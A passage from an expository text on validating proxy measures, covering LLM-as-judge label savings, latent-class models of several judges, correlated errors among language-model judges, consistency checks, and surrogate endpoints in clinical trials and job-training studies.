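where ρ is the correlation between verdict and outcome. For the old version of the assistant ρ is 0.50, so 100 labels are worth at most 133. For the new version it is 0.32, and 100 labels are worth at most 112.

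Their main theorem concerns judges that are no better than the model they evaluate. If a judge agrees with the true outcomes at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds, then ρ² is at most one half. The judge can therefore save at most half the labels.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. A judge that passed every answer would agree with the truth 90% of the time. Compared with that judge, a real judge gains agreement for each wrong answer it fails and loses agreement for each correct answer it fails. If its agreement is 90% or lower, at least half the answers it fails must be correct.

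In the best case, the judge fails all the wrong answers and an equal number of correct ones, so it fails 20% of all answers. Every passed answer is then correct, and a failed answer is as likely to be correct as wrong. The variance per case falls from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the evaluator still needs 56% as many labels as without the judge. For a model that succeeds a fraction b of the time, the same calculation shows that the judge can reduce the number of labels by a factor of at most 2b. A judge can therefore come close to halving the number of labels only if the model is nearly always right. If the model is right 60% of the time, the judge can reduce the number by at most a sixth.

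In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the factor stayed below two on MT-Bench. On MMLU it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger.

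A judge can reduce the number of labels needed by more when judging is easier than doing the task. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, PPI++ can reduce the number by a factor of at most 2/ε, so a judge with a quarter of the model's mistakes might cut it to as little as an eighth. Choosing labels separately within groups of similar questions can also help, though in their tests this rarely gained more than a factor of two over the same method without a judge.

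In Landesberg and Narayan's later benchmark, labels on 5% of the cases were enough to rank nearly all pairs of systems correctly. This result is consistent with the theorem, which applies when an evaluator assumes nothing about how the judge's errors carry over from one model to another and has to learn them from each model's own labels. The benchmark used graded outcomes, and it calibrated the judge for the other systems with one system's labels.

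## Checks when no outcomes have been labelled

Suppose the company has verdicts on both versions of its assistant but has not followed up with any users. If it assumes that 80% of passed answers and 30% of failed ones solve the user's problem in both versions, the verdict is sufficient. If it assumes instead that only 65% of the new version's passed answers do, the verdict is not sufficient. Both assumptions fit the verdicts, and so does any other solve rate from 0% to 100%. A check without labels therefore needs an assumption from outside the data, such as that a certain edit makes no difference to users or that two judges make their mistakes independently. When the check fails, either the proxy is insufficient or the assumption is false.

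Labels from an earlier version don't remove this problem. Suppose we know everything about one labelled population and everything except the outcomes about a second. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that we can then work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in the second population only if our assumptions about how the populations differ allow just one relation between inputs and outcomes there. So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of difference between populations.

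In their example, the same data give two different error rates for every classifier, depending on what is assumed to stay constant. The company faces the same choice when it has labels for the old version only. If a pass is as likely to indicate a solved problem as it was for the old version, the estimate is that the new version solves 65% of problems. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the estimate is 80%. The data don't favour either estimate, and both are above the true rate of 54.5%.

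Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy, and then predicts accuracy in new data from the share of cases above that threshold. On a range of image and text datasets, its errors were two to four times smaller than those of earlier methods. But if the company applied the method to its judge, the threshold would be the pass mark, because the old version's pass rate and solve rate are both 60%. The method would then predict a solve rate for the new version equal to its pass rate, 70%. Garg and colleagues say that their method, like any other, must fail on some changes.

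### Edits with a known effect

An evaluator who knows what an edit does to the outcome can test the proxy without observing the outcome. Causal researchers call an edit that should have no effect a negative control, and one that should have an effect a positive control. If the proxy is sufficient and the calibration function f is correct for both the original and the edited answers, then for an edit that makes no difference to users

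$$E[f(S,X)\mid \text{edited}] = E[Y\mid \text{edited}] = E[Y\mid \text{original}] = E[f(S,X)\mid \text{original}].$$

The outer equalities follow from sufficiency and comparability, and the middle one is the borrowed assumption. The average calibrated score must therefore stay the same, or fall by δ if the edit is known to lower the average outcome by δ.

The company doesn't always need to know f. With a pass-or-fail verdict, the calibrated score changes by [f(pass) − f(fail)] times the change in the pass rate, so the pass rate must stay the same unless the verdict carries no information. With a graded score, the average of f can stay constant while the distribution of scores changes. But if an edit raises the share of answers scoring above each possible threshold, the average of any f that increases with the score must also rise, and the company can reject the proxy without knowing f.

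Suppose the company adds a polite closing paragraph to a sample of old answers, and 6% of the verdicts change from fail to pass while 2% change from pass to fail. The pass rate rises by four points and the calibrated estimate by two. Because the judge scores the same answers before and after, about 380 answers are enough for an 80% chance of detecting this change. The control is far cheaper than an audit, which needs about 3,700 labels to detect a two-point bias. However, it measures only the bias that this edit causes.

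The control also depends on the edit being harmless. If the extra paragraph buries the solution and the judge correctly marks the answer down, the company will reject a good judge. It can reduce this risk by assuming only that the padding doesn't help users, and counting only a higher score against the judge.

Planted errors are harder to interpret. Suppose the company changes a crucial step in 100 of 1,000 old answers so that none of the 100 solves its problem, and the judge fails them all. The true solve rate drops from 60% to 54%, because 60 of the altered answers used to work. The pass rate also drops from 60% to 54%, but the calibrated estimate drops only from 60% to 57%, because failed answers ordinarily solve 30% of problems and these solve none. The judge's verdict is therefore not sufficient for this comparison, even though the judge caught every planted error. Planted errors give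 a reasonable test of whether the score falls, but a test of how far it falls may reject a judge that catches them all.

Landesberg and Narayan's deliberately unhelpful system shows the difference. Its calibrated score was correctly the lowest of the five, but still far too high. Their clone of the base system was in effect a negative control, and comparing its average calibrated score with the base system's would have tested the judge without any labels.

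Answer order is another negative control. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models to choose the better of two answers in 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with known correct choices. The better answer appeared first or second at random, so a judge unaffected by order should choose each position about half the time. All nine favoured the first position, despite an instruction meant to prevent this. The majority vote was still right on 92.7% of pairs. Randomising the order stops the bias from favouring one system, but a company that always put its new version's answer first would overstate the improvement.

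In a second task, the same models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Changing the judge's instructions had little effect on average. The panel's accuracy was 72.0% with the original instructions, 72.5% with different wording and 72.9% with the possible answers in reverse order. These checks change only the prompt and not the text under evaluation, so a judge could pass them and still reward padding. A stable average can also hide many individual changes that cancel out.

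Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had language models estimate the probability of future events and then asked the same questions in different words. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, gave substantially different probabilities for 56% of questions from prediction markets and 53% of questions based on news articles. A difference counts as substantial here if it is at least as serious as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. These changes refute sufficiency only if they shift the average, but they are a problem for an evaluator who relies on individual scores even if they cancel out.

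As a positive control on their estimation method, Persson and colleagues added effects of known size to the Upworthy click rates, then created artificial proxies by adding noise to the altered rates. The calibrated estimates closely tracked the added effect when 91% of the variance in the averaged proxy was signal, recovered about half of it when 53% was signal, and recovered almost none when 9% was. The test shows how noise hides a real effect, but it could not reveal a flaw in GPT-4o mini's predictions because the artificial proxies were not built from them.

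### Inferring error rates from several judges

Medical researchers often have two imperfect tests for a disease and no certain way to tell who has it. They can still estimate both tests' error rates from the pattern of agreement if they assume that the tests' errors are independent given the patient's true condition. These models are called latent-class models because each case's true class is unobserved. An evaluator can apply them to judges by treating "solves the problem" as the condition.

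Two judges produce four possible patterns of verdicts. The shares of the four patterns add up to one, so they give only three independent equations. These cannot determine the five unknowns, which are the share of good answers and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. A second population with a different share of good answers adds three more equations but only one more unknown, provided each judge has the same error rates in both populations.

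| Judges | Populations | Unknowns | Observed frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 14 |

In general, R judges and S populations give 2R + S unknowns and (2^R − 1)S observed frequencies. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, derived these counts and solved the case of two tests in two populations. The assumption of independent errors doesn't mean that the verdicts are independent, a distinction that *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) accuses an earlier method of missing. Two good judges agree more often than chance because both respond to the truth. If p is the share of good answers and J is each judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the covariance of their verdicts is

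$$\text{Cov}(S_1,S_2) = p\,(1-p)\,J_1\,J_2.$$

This covariance and the two pass rates are the three free quantities in each population, and they give the equations for p and the error rates.

Hui and Walter's example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine. They used 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium in Missouri. The model estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis proven by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimates agree well with these results, but checking them required patients who were in effect labelled cases.

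The equations always have a mirror-image solution, in which good and bad answers are swapped, and so are each judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Hui and Walter choose between the two solutions by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. Someone using judges has to make a similar choice, and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) picks the solution that agrees better with the majority vote, which assumes that the majority is usually right.

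Lewis and Torgerson (2012) warn in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that the estimates can be very poor when the populations have similar shares of cases. Two versions of an assistant may differ by a few points, far less than a school district and a sanatorium do. Using the two versions as the two populations also requires the company to assume that each judge's error rates are the same for both versions, which is false for the company's judge.

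This can cause a large error. Suppose the company adds a second judge with the same error rates as the first, and the two err independently within each version. Of every 1,000 answers from the old version, both judges pass 420, each passes 180 that the other fails, and both fail 220. For the new version, the figures are 512, 188 and 112. Hui and Walter's model fits these counts exactly, with estimates that each judge passes 74% of good answers and 18% of bad ones, and that the old version solves 75% of problems and the new one 93%. The true solve rates are 60% and 54.5%, so the model gives a gain of about 18 points when there was a loss of 5.5. Because the model has six equations and six unknowns, no equation is left over to detect the error.

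A third judge with the same flaw would reveal it. The solution for two judges predicts that all three will pass 307 of every 1,000 old answers and 378 of every 1,000 new ones, but they would actually pass 318 and 388. No values of the eight unknowns fit all 14 frequencies, so with enough unlabelled answers the company could reject the model's combination of independent errors and stable error rates.

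But the company can't use the six spare equations to check whether the judges measure the right thing. Suppose three judges respond only to length, and each independently passes 90% of long answers and 20% of short ones. If 40% of the old version's answers are long and 70% of the new version's are, the model fits all 14 frequencies perfectly. It estimates that the share of good answers has risen from 40% to 70%, and that each judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. These estimates are correct if "good" means "long", and they would be the same even if the new version solved no problems.

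The most widely used latent-class method for several raters is Dawid and Skene's, published in 1979. It begins with a guess at the true class of each item, often the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates as if the guess were correct. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item belongs to each class, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

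The method assumes that each item belongs to one of a few classes and that nothing else about the item affects the judges' errors. If answers vary continuously in quality, even independent judges tend to make mistakes on the same borderline cases. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when Dawid and Skene's classes are applied to continuous quality, the estimates converge on the class model closest to the data as the number of items grows. That model is still wrong, so collecting more verdicts cannot remove the error.

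Medical tests often violate independence too. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons: the tests may measure the same substance, or they may all work better on severe cases. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* reports a simulation with two highly dependent tests, in which a model that assumed independence did not detect the dependence and its estimates of the tests' accuracy were off by up to 20%.

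An evaluator can add terms for dependence, but Lewis and Torgerson point out that each one uses up an equation. Three judges form three pairs, and each pair may need one term for good answers and another for bad ones. Those six terms use all six spare equations, so the model can no longer be tested. The same happens in *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, which compares two coronavirus tests in three groups of people. The independent model has nine equations for seven unknowns, and the two terms for dependence use the two spare equations. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* finds that assuming the wrong form of dependence can also bias the estimates.

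### Errors that language models share

Language models make many of the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

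Some of this overlap must come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option, which would also mislead people answering independently. But models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors than others did. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size. A panel of the best models may therefore be less independent than a panel of weaker ones.

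Kohli measured what this costs a panel of judges. The nine models came from seven families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the main test was the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each of the 1,000 items had ratings from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with their majority. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges are worth

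$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

independent ones. With φ = 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, so choosing one judge per company does not prevent correlated errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar and reduced the panel's value to that of 1.9 independent judges.

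A third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of these "errors" may be defensible minority opinions. This does not fully explain the result, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also estimated that ten human raters would be equivalent to 4 to 6 independent ones, but simulated them by drawing ten ratings per item independently from the pooled responses. The simulation therefore leaves out any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes, and probably overstates how independent human raters are.

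Dawid and Skene's method did not recover the lost information. It was right on 70.7% of the main items, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. It did slightly better than the majority on a task with two answers (89.5% against 88.7%) and about equally well on the other two datasets. When judges share errors, the method can count their agreement as accuracy and give the most weight to the judges that agree with one another most often.

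Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are designed to score against fixed criteria. The judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper suggests several possible causes, including overly literal reading, similar training and unwritten conventions among the human raters, but its data can't distinguish between them. If unwritten conventions are the cause, some of the shared errors come from the instructions rather than the judges.

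These results undermine methods that treat agreement as evidence of accuracy. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* notes that a measure of disagreement gives a panel the same score whether it is unanimously right or unanimously wrong. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) gives less weight to judges that discriminate poorly between models, but still assumes that judges' errors are independent. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and recommend using true answers to measure each judge's errors on each model.

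### Alarms from disagreement

Agreement between judges can mislead, but if they disagree about a case with a single correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this to build an alarm that doesn't assume the judges' errors are independent. The evaluator sets a minimum accuracy and considers every possible number of cases for which each answer is correct. If no possible answer key lets all the judges reach the minimum, at least one of them falls short.

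The demonstration uses 25 comparisons of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's creators each decided whether answer A was better, answer B was better or the two were tied.

| Number of verdicts | A better | B better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Benchmark's creators | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose the evaluator requires both graders to be right on more than two-thirds of the cases of each type. The creators declared only three ties, so there can be at most four true ties. They preferred A only four times, so A can be truly better at most five times. That leaves at least 16 cases where B is better. GPT-4 chose B only ten times, so it is right on at most 62.5% of those cases, which is below two-thirds. The evaluator can therefore tell that the requirement is impossible to meet without looking at any of the answers.

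Corrada-Emmanuel makes the stronger claim that the two graders cannot both exceed 50% on every type, and *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) lowers the figure to 46%. The published counts contradict both claims. Under an answer key with six cases for A, 14 for B and five ties, GPT-4 is right on 83% of the A cases, 71% of the B cases and 100% of the ties, and the creators are right on 67%, 100% and 60%. This key is also consistent with how the two graders' verdicts matched up case by case. The method is sound, but on these data the alarm should be triggered only by a stricter requirement.

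Even when the alarm is correct, it doesn't show which judge is at fault, and it doesn't go off when all the judges make the same mistake. It also tests accuracy, not sufficiency. A judge's verdict can be sufficient even if it agrees with the outcome only slightly more often than chance, so an alarm about low accuracy is not by itself evidence of a bias towards one version.

### Logical consistency

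Some questions have answers that nobody can grade yet, such as whether an event will happen by 2028, but answers to related questions should still be logically consistent. An event and its opposite cannot both happen, and one of them must, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues proposed using such rules to evaluate models on questions that people cannot grade, and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke even the rule about opposites.

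Paleka and colleagues extended the approach to ten rules. To measure a violation, they calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, whatever happened. For an event with forecast a and its opposite with forecast b, this profit is

$$V(a,b) = -2\log\left(\sqrt{a\,(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right).$$

The inconsistency score is zero when a and b, the forecasts for a question and its opposite, satisfy a + b = 1. It is about 0.01, the threshold for failing a check, when the forecasts are 50% and 60%. The same discrepancy scores higher near 0% or 100%. By this standard, o1-mini failed the check on opposites for 58% of prediction-market questions and 52% of news questions.

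Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency is related to accuracy, using 242 prediction-market questions and 1,000 news questions whose answers had become known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so a lower score is better. The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with the Brier score across forecasters.

| Rule | Prediction markets | News |
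|---|---|---|
| Chance of A, times chance of B if A happens, equals chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chance of both A and B lies within the limits set by each | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Same question in different words gets the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency with the rule about conditional probabilities correlated closely with accuracy on both sets of questions. Consistency with the rule about opposites did not predict accuracy on the news questions, where the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate. A second measure of inconsistency, based on the variation expected from repeated sampling, gave higher overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

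All these figures are imprecise because Paleka and colleagues tested only eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes at most about 16 forecasters. With 16, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.15 to 0.84. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate, so part of the correlation reflects general ability. For comparison, errors on the MMLU knowledge test correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency therefore seems to predict forecasting accuracy somewhat better than a general test does, at least when the evaluator combines several rules.

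Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by making them more consistent. They adjusted its forecasts on related questions until no trader could profit from the contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules. So although consistency tracked accuracy across existing models, it was not sufficient for comparing a model before and after this change. In the extreme case, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and paraphrases perfectly, even though its forecasts contain no information.

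An evaluator can apply similar rules to a judge. If the answers have a true order and the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those preferences must be wrong. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer will pass this check.

### Overlap with the labelled data

An evaluator with labels from an earlier period or version can check whether the new data resemble the labelled data, which is part of what comparability requires. This check needs only S and X.

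Persson and colleagues turn the degree of resemblance into a limit on the error. For each arm t, let TV_t be the total variation distance between the labelled and new data, which is 0 if S and X have identical distributions in both and 1 if they have no values in common. If the outcome always lies between −B and B, then so does f. Replacing the labelled data with the new data can therefore change an arm's average prediction by at most 2B × TV_t. The estimated effect is the difference between two such averages, so the effects in the labelled and new data can differ by at most

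$$2B\,(\text{TV}_0+\text{TV}_1).$$

They calculated this limit for the Upworthy headlines, using the same split between early and late experiments as in their residual test. The distances were 0.828 and 0.821, so only about 18% of each distribution overlapped. A split by date was likely to produce little overlap because calendar week was one of the inputs. With B = 1, the limit is 3.30.

A click rate lies between 0 and 1, so an effect on it lies between −1 and 1. Two effects can therefore never differ by more than 2, and a limit of 3.30 rules out nothing. The limit can be halved to 1.65 because click rates cannot be negative, but this is still far too large to be useful when the effect of question headlines was 0.116 percentage points. Even if the company that ran the site had been sure that no predicted click rate could exceed 5%, the limit would have been about eight percentage points,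 or 70 times the effect.

The actual discrepancy was at most 0.013 percentage points. The limit was loose partly because it allows for the most erratic calibration function possible and includes changes that affect both arms equally, which cancel in the comparison. In simulations where Persson and colleagues shifted the proxy in one arm, the limit always held but was at least eight times the actual discrepancy. A large limit is therefore not evidence of a large error, although a small one would be reassuring about the change in S and X.

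The share of new cases outside the range of the labelled data is often more informative. Suppose 5% of the new version's questions are in a language absent from the company's labelled data. The solve rate for those questions could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the company can only narrow the overall rate to a range five percentage points wide, which is as large as the gain it predicted.

All these calculations assume that f remains correct wherever the new and labelled data overlap, so they can't detect a change in how the proxy relates to the outcome. Landesberg and Narayan measure the overlap between two systems' score distributions with the Bhattacharyya affinity, which is 1 when the distributions are identical. They recommend a value of at least 0.85 before reweighting one system's past results to evaluate another. The assistant's two versions have an affinity of 0.99, and both verdicts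 are common in each version. The company's prediction for the new version is still 10.5 points too high, because a pass no longer predicts the outcome as it did for the old version.

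## Completed trials in medicine and economics

Medical researchers and economists have often relied on a proxy and learned the true outcome years later. These cases show how well proxies work in practice, and some of the failures changed how researchers test proxies.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so drugs that suppress the beats seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild or no symptoms.

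According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried three drugs on 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and the investigators randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already shown the desired change in the proxy. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%), and the investigators stopped giving both drugs.

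The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), counted 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia caused 43 deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo, although the drugs were supposed to prevent such deaths. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo. Nonfatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in both groups, so they gave no warning of the higher death rate. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths.

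The death rates refute sufficiency only if we also assume that patients with fewer extra beats are no more likely to die, which was the reason for suppressing the beats. Without that assumption, the death rates could be consistent with sufficiency. If the drugs changed the number of extra beats in most patients, the distribution of the proxy could differ greatly between the groups, and a difference of 4.8 points in mortality would be well within the limit V.

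*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended the trial's result to patients with other heart conditions, for whom there is little direct evidence. This is a comparability problem, because the trial studied only a narrow group of heart attack survivors.

### Testing a surrogate within one trial

Prentice published the formal definition of a surrogate in the same year as the preliminary report. Researchers usually apply it by checking that the treatment affects both the surrogate and the outcome, that the surrogate predicts the outcome, and that the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome once the surrogate is known. The last check is the hardest to pass convincingly because a small trial may fail to detect a remaining effect.

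In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed measuring the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains. Let β be the treatment's coefficient in a regression of the outcome on the treatment alone, and β_S its coefficient when the regression also includes the surrogate. The proportion explained is

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}.$$

A sufficient surrogate leaves β_S at zero, so it explains 100% of the treatment effect. But estimates of this proportion are usually too imprecise to be useful. If β is z standard errors from zero and including the surrogate barely changes the standard error, the estimated proportion has a standard error of about 1/z when its true value is 100%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting its treatment effect has an expected z of 2.8, so a typical 95% interval would run from 30% to 170%. To have an 80% chance of showing that the surrogate explains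 more than half the effect, a trial needs an expected z of 5.6 and therefore four times as many patients.

The proportion explained can also fall below 0% or exceed 100%, so it isn't a true proportion. In the assistant example, the new version lowers the share of solved problems by 5.5 points overall and by 9.8 points when the regression includes the verdict, so the proportion explained is −78%. In the streaming example, watching fully mediates the effect on renewals, but the proportion explained is 357%, because the overall effect is +2.5 points and the coefficient falls to −6.4 when the regression holds watching fixed.

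### Testing a surrogate across many trials

Daniels and Hughes in 1997, and Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues in 2000, proposed using trials rather than patients as the units of analysis. Each trial i has an effect on the surrogate, τ_S,i, and an effect on the outcome, τ_Y,i. The basic model is a line relating the two:

$$\tau_{Y,i} = a + b\,\tau_{S,i} + e_i$$

The trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line explains:

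$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(e)}{\text{Var}(\tau_Y)}$$

Daniels and Hughes used a Bayesian model for AIDS trials. Buyse and Molenberghs's group used individual patients' data to measure the association between proxy and outcome across patients as well as across trials. Both methods account for sampling noise in each trial's estimated effects.

The following example has six imaginary cancer trials, each large enough to measure its treatment's effects almost exactly. The surrogate is progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies.

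| Trial | Months gained before progression | Months of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.5 |

The best-fit line through these points predicts half a month of extra life for each month of delay in progression, with an R-squared of 0.59. For a new drug that delays progression by three months, the line predicts 1.5 extra months of life. But the 95% prediction interval runs from −1.1 to 4.1 months, so the drug might shorten life.

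In 2006, Burzykowski and Buyse introduced the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the prediction interval for the outcome effect excludes zero. In the example, the threshold is 5.9 months, and only trial 6 exceeds it. Many more trials with the same slope and scatter would lower the threshold only to about 3.4 months, because the remaining scatter reflects real differences between drugs. A surrogate with a modest R-squared can therefore support a decision about a drug with a large effect on the surrogate, provided the new drug belongs to the same population as the old ones.

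### Cancer surrogates

Surrogates have worked best in early-stage cancer. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, the time until cancer returns or the patient dies was a good surrogate for overall survival after surgery for colon cancer, gastric cancer, melanoma and HER2-positive breast cancer. The time until cancer spreads worked well in localised prostate cancer. But in most advanced solid tumours, neither tumour shrinkage nor progression-free survival was an acceptable surrogate for overall survival.

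A surrogate can also predict individual patients' outcomes well without predicting treatment effects. In breast cancer, a pathological complete response means that no invasive cancer remains after treatment given before surgery. Across trials, a treatment's effect on this response did not predict well its effect on event-free survival, the time until the disease progresses, the disease returns or the patient dies. The distinction matters because companies often present patient-level evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* describes an appraisal for NICE, which decides which treatments England's health service should fund. In the reported data, patients with a complete response died at about half the rate of other patients. This difference could arise because healthier patients both respond better and live longer, even if raising the response rate prevented no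 deaths.

The same appraisal reported a correlation of 0.82 between median event-free survival and median overall survival. Both medians can be higher in studies that enrol healthier patients, so this correlation is also weak evidence about treatment effects. Across the cancer appraisals in the review, only six of 37 proposed surrogates had any explicit measure of association.

*Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* examined 73 uses of cancer drugs that had no documented survival benefit. For 35, the reviewers found no published study of how well the surrogate predicted survival. Among the other 38, the surrogate's correlation with survival was high for ten, moderate for seven and low for 21. A high correlation did not guarantee that a drug extended life, since six of the 34 uses with evidence of no survival benefit had a highly correlated surrogate.

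How strict a test is depends on whether its thresholds apply to the estimated correlation or to the interval around it. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes the standard of Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care. The institute rates a surrogate as highly reliable if the entire 95% interval for the trial-level correlation is at least 0.85, and as invalid if the entire interval is at most 0.70. It rates anything else as medium or uncertain. *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* applies the same two thresholds to the estimated correlation.

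With 15 trials, the estimated correlation must be at least about 0.95 for the usual confidence interval to stay above 0.85. *Surrogate endpoints in advanced sarcoma trials* had 15 pairs of effects and found an R-squared of at most 0.60, or a correlation of at most 0.77. It classified every surrogate as medium under the German rules. A "medium" rating can therefore mean that there are too few trials to tell a fairly good surrogate from a poor one.

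### Accelerated approval

The US Food and Drug Administration created accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. The company usually has to confirm the benefit in a later trial. The "reasonably likely" standard is weaker than trial-level validation, because the agency can rely on biological evidence when there are too few earlier trials to estimate an R-squared.

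The main argument for accelerated approval is that patients with a fatal disease may die while researchers wait for survival data. Survival is also an imperfect measure of what a drug does. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* notes that follow-up may be too short and that treatments patients receive after progression can distort the comparison. Suppose a new drug adds six months of life if taken immediately and four months if taken after tumours grow. If everyone in the control group switches to it after progression, the trial will find a survival gain of only two months. Such switching can weaken the trial-level correlation, so a low R-squared doesn't always mean that the surrogate is a poor one.

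Critics reply that surrogates save less time than their supporters suggest. The article on prostate cancer cites an analysis that found a relatively limited gain in time, and a review in which only 14% of cancer approvals based on surrogates later showed improved survival. Some of the drugs in the other 86% may also extend life, since a missing or inconclusive trial counts as no demonstrated improvement. In the Chinese review, the survival benefit was unknown or impossible to evaluate for 39 of the 73 uses. Critics object to this uncertainty too, because patients may take an expensive or toxic drug for years without anyone learning whether it helps.

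The two sides disagree partly about what happens after approval. If companies finish confirmatory trials quickly and regulators withdraw drugs that fail, a mistaken approval does limited harm. But if patients and doctors become unwilling to join a trial once the drug is available, the surrogate may remain the only evidence. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval.

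### The surrogate index and job training

Economists usually have fewer comparable trials than oncologists but more measurements of each person. Athey and colleagues developed the surrogate index, which uses those measurements to predict the long-term outcome. They tested it on Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial of the programme recorded people's employment and earnings every quarter for nine years.

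The study treated Riverside County as the new experiment, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, and withheld its long-term outcomes. It used data on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to estimate how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt predicted average employment over nine years. It then applied this relationship to Riverside and compared the predicted averages of the two groups.

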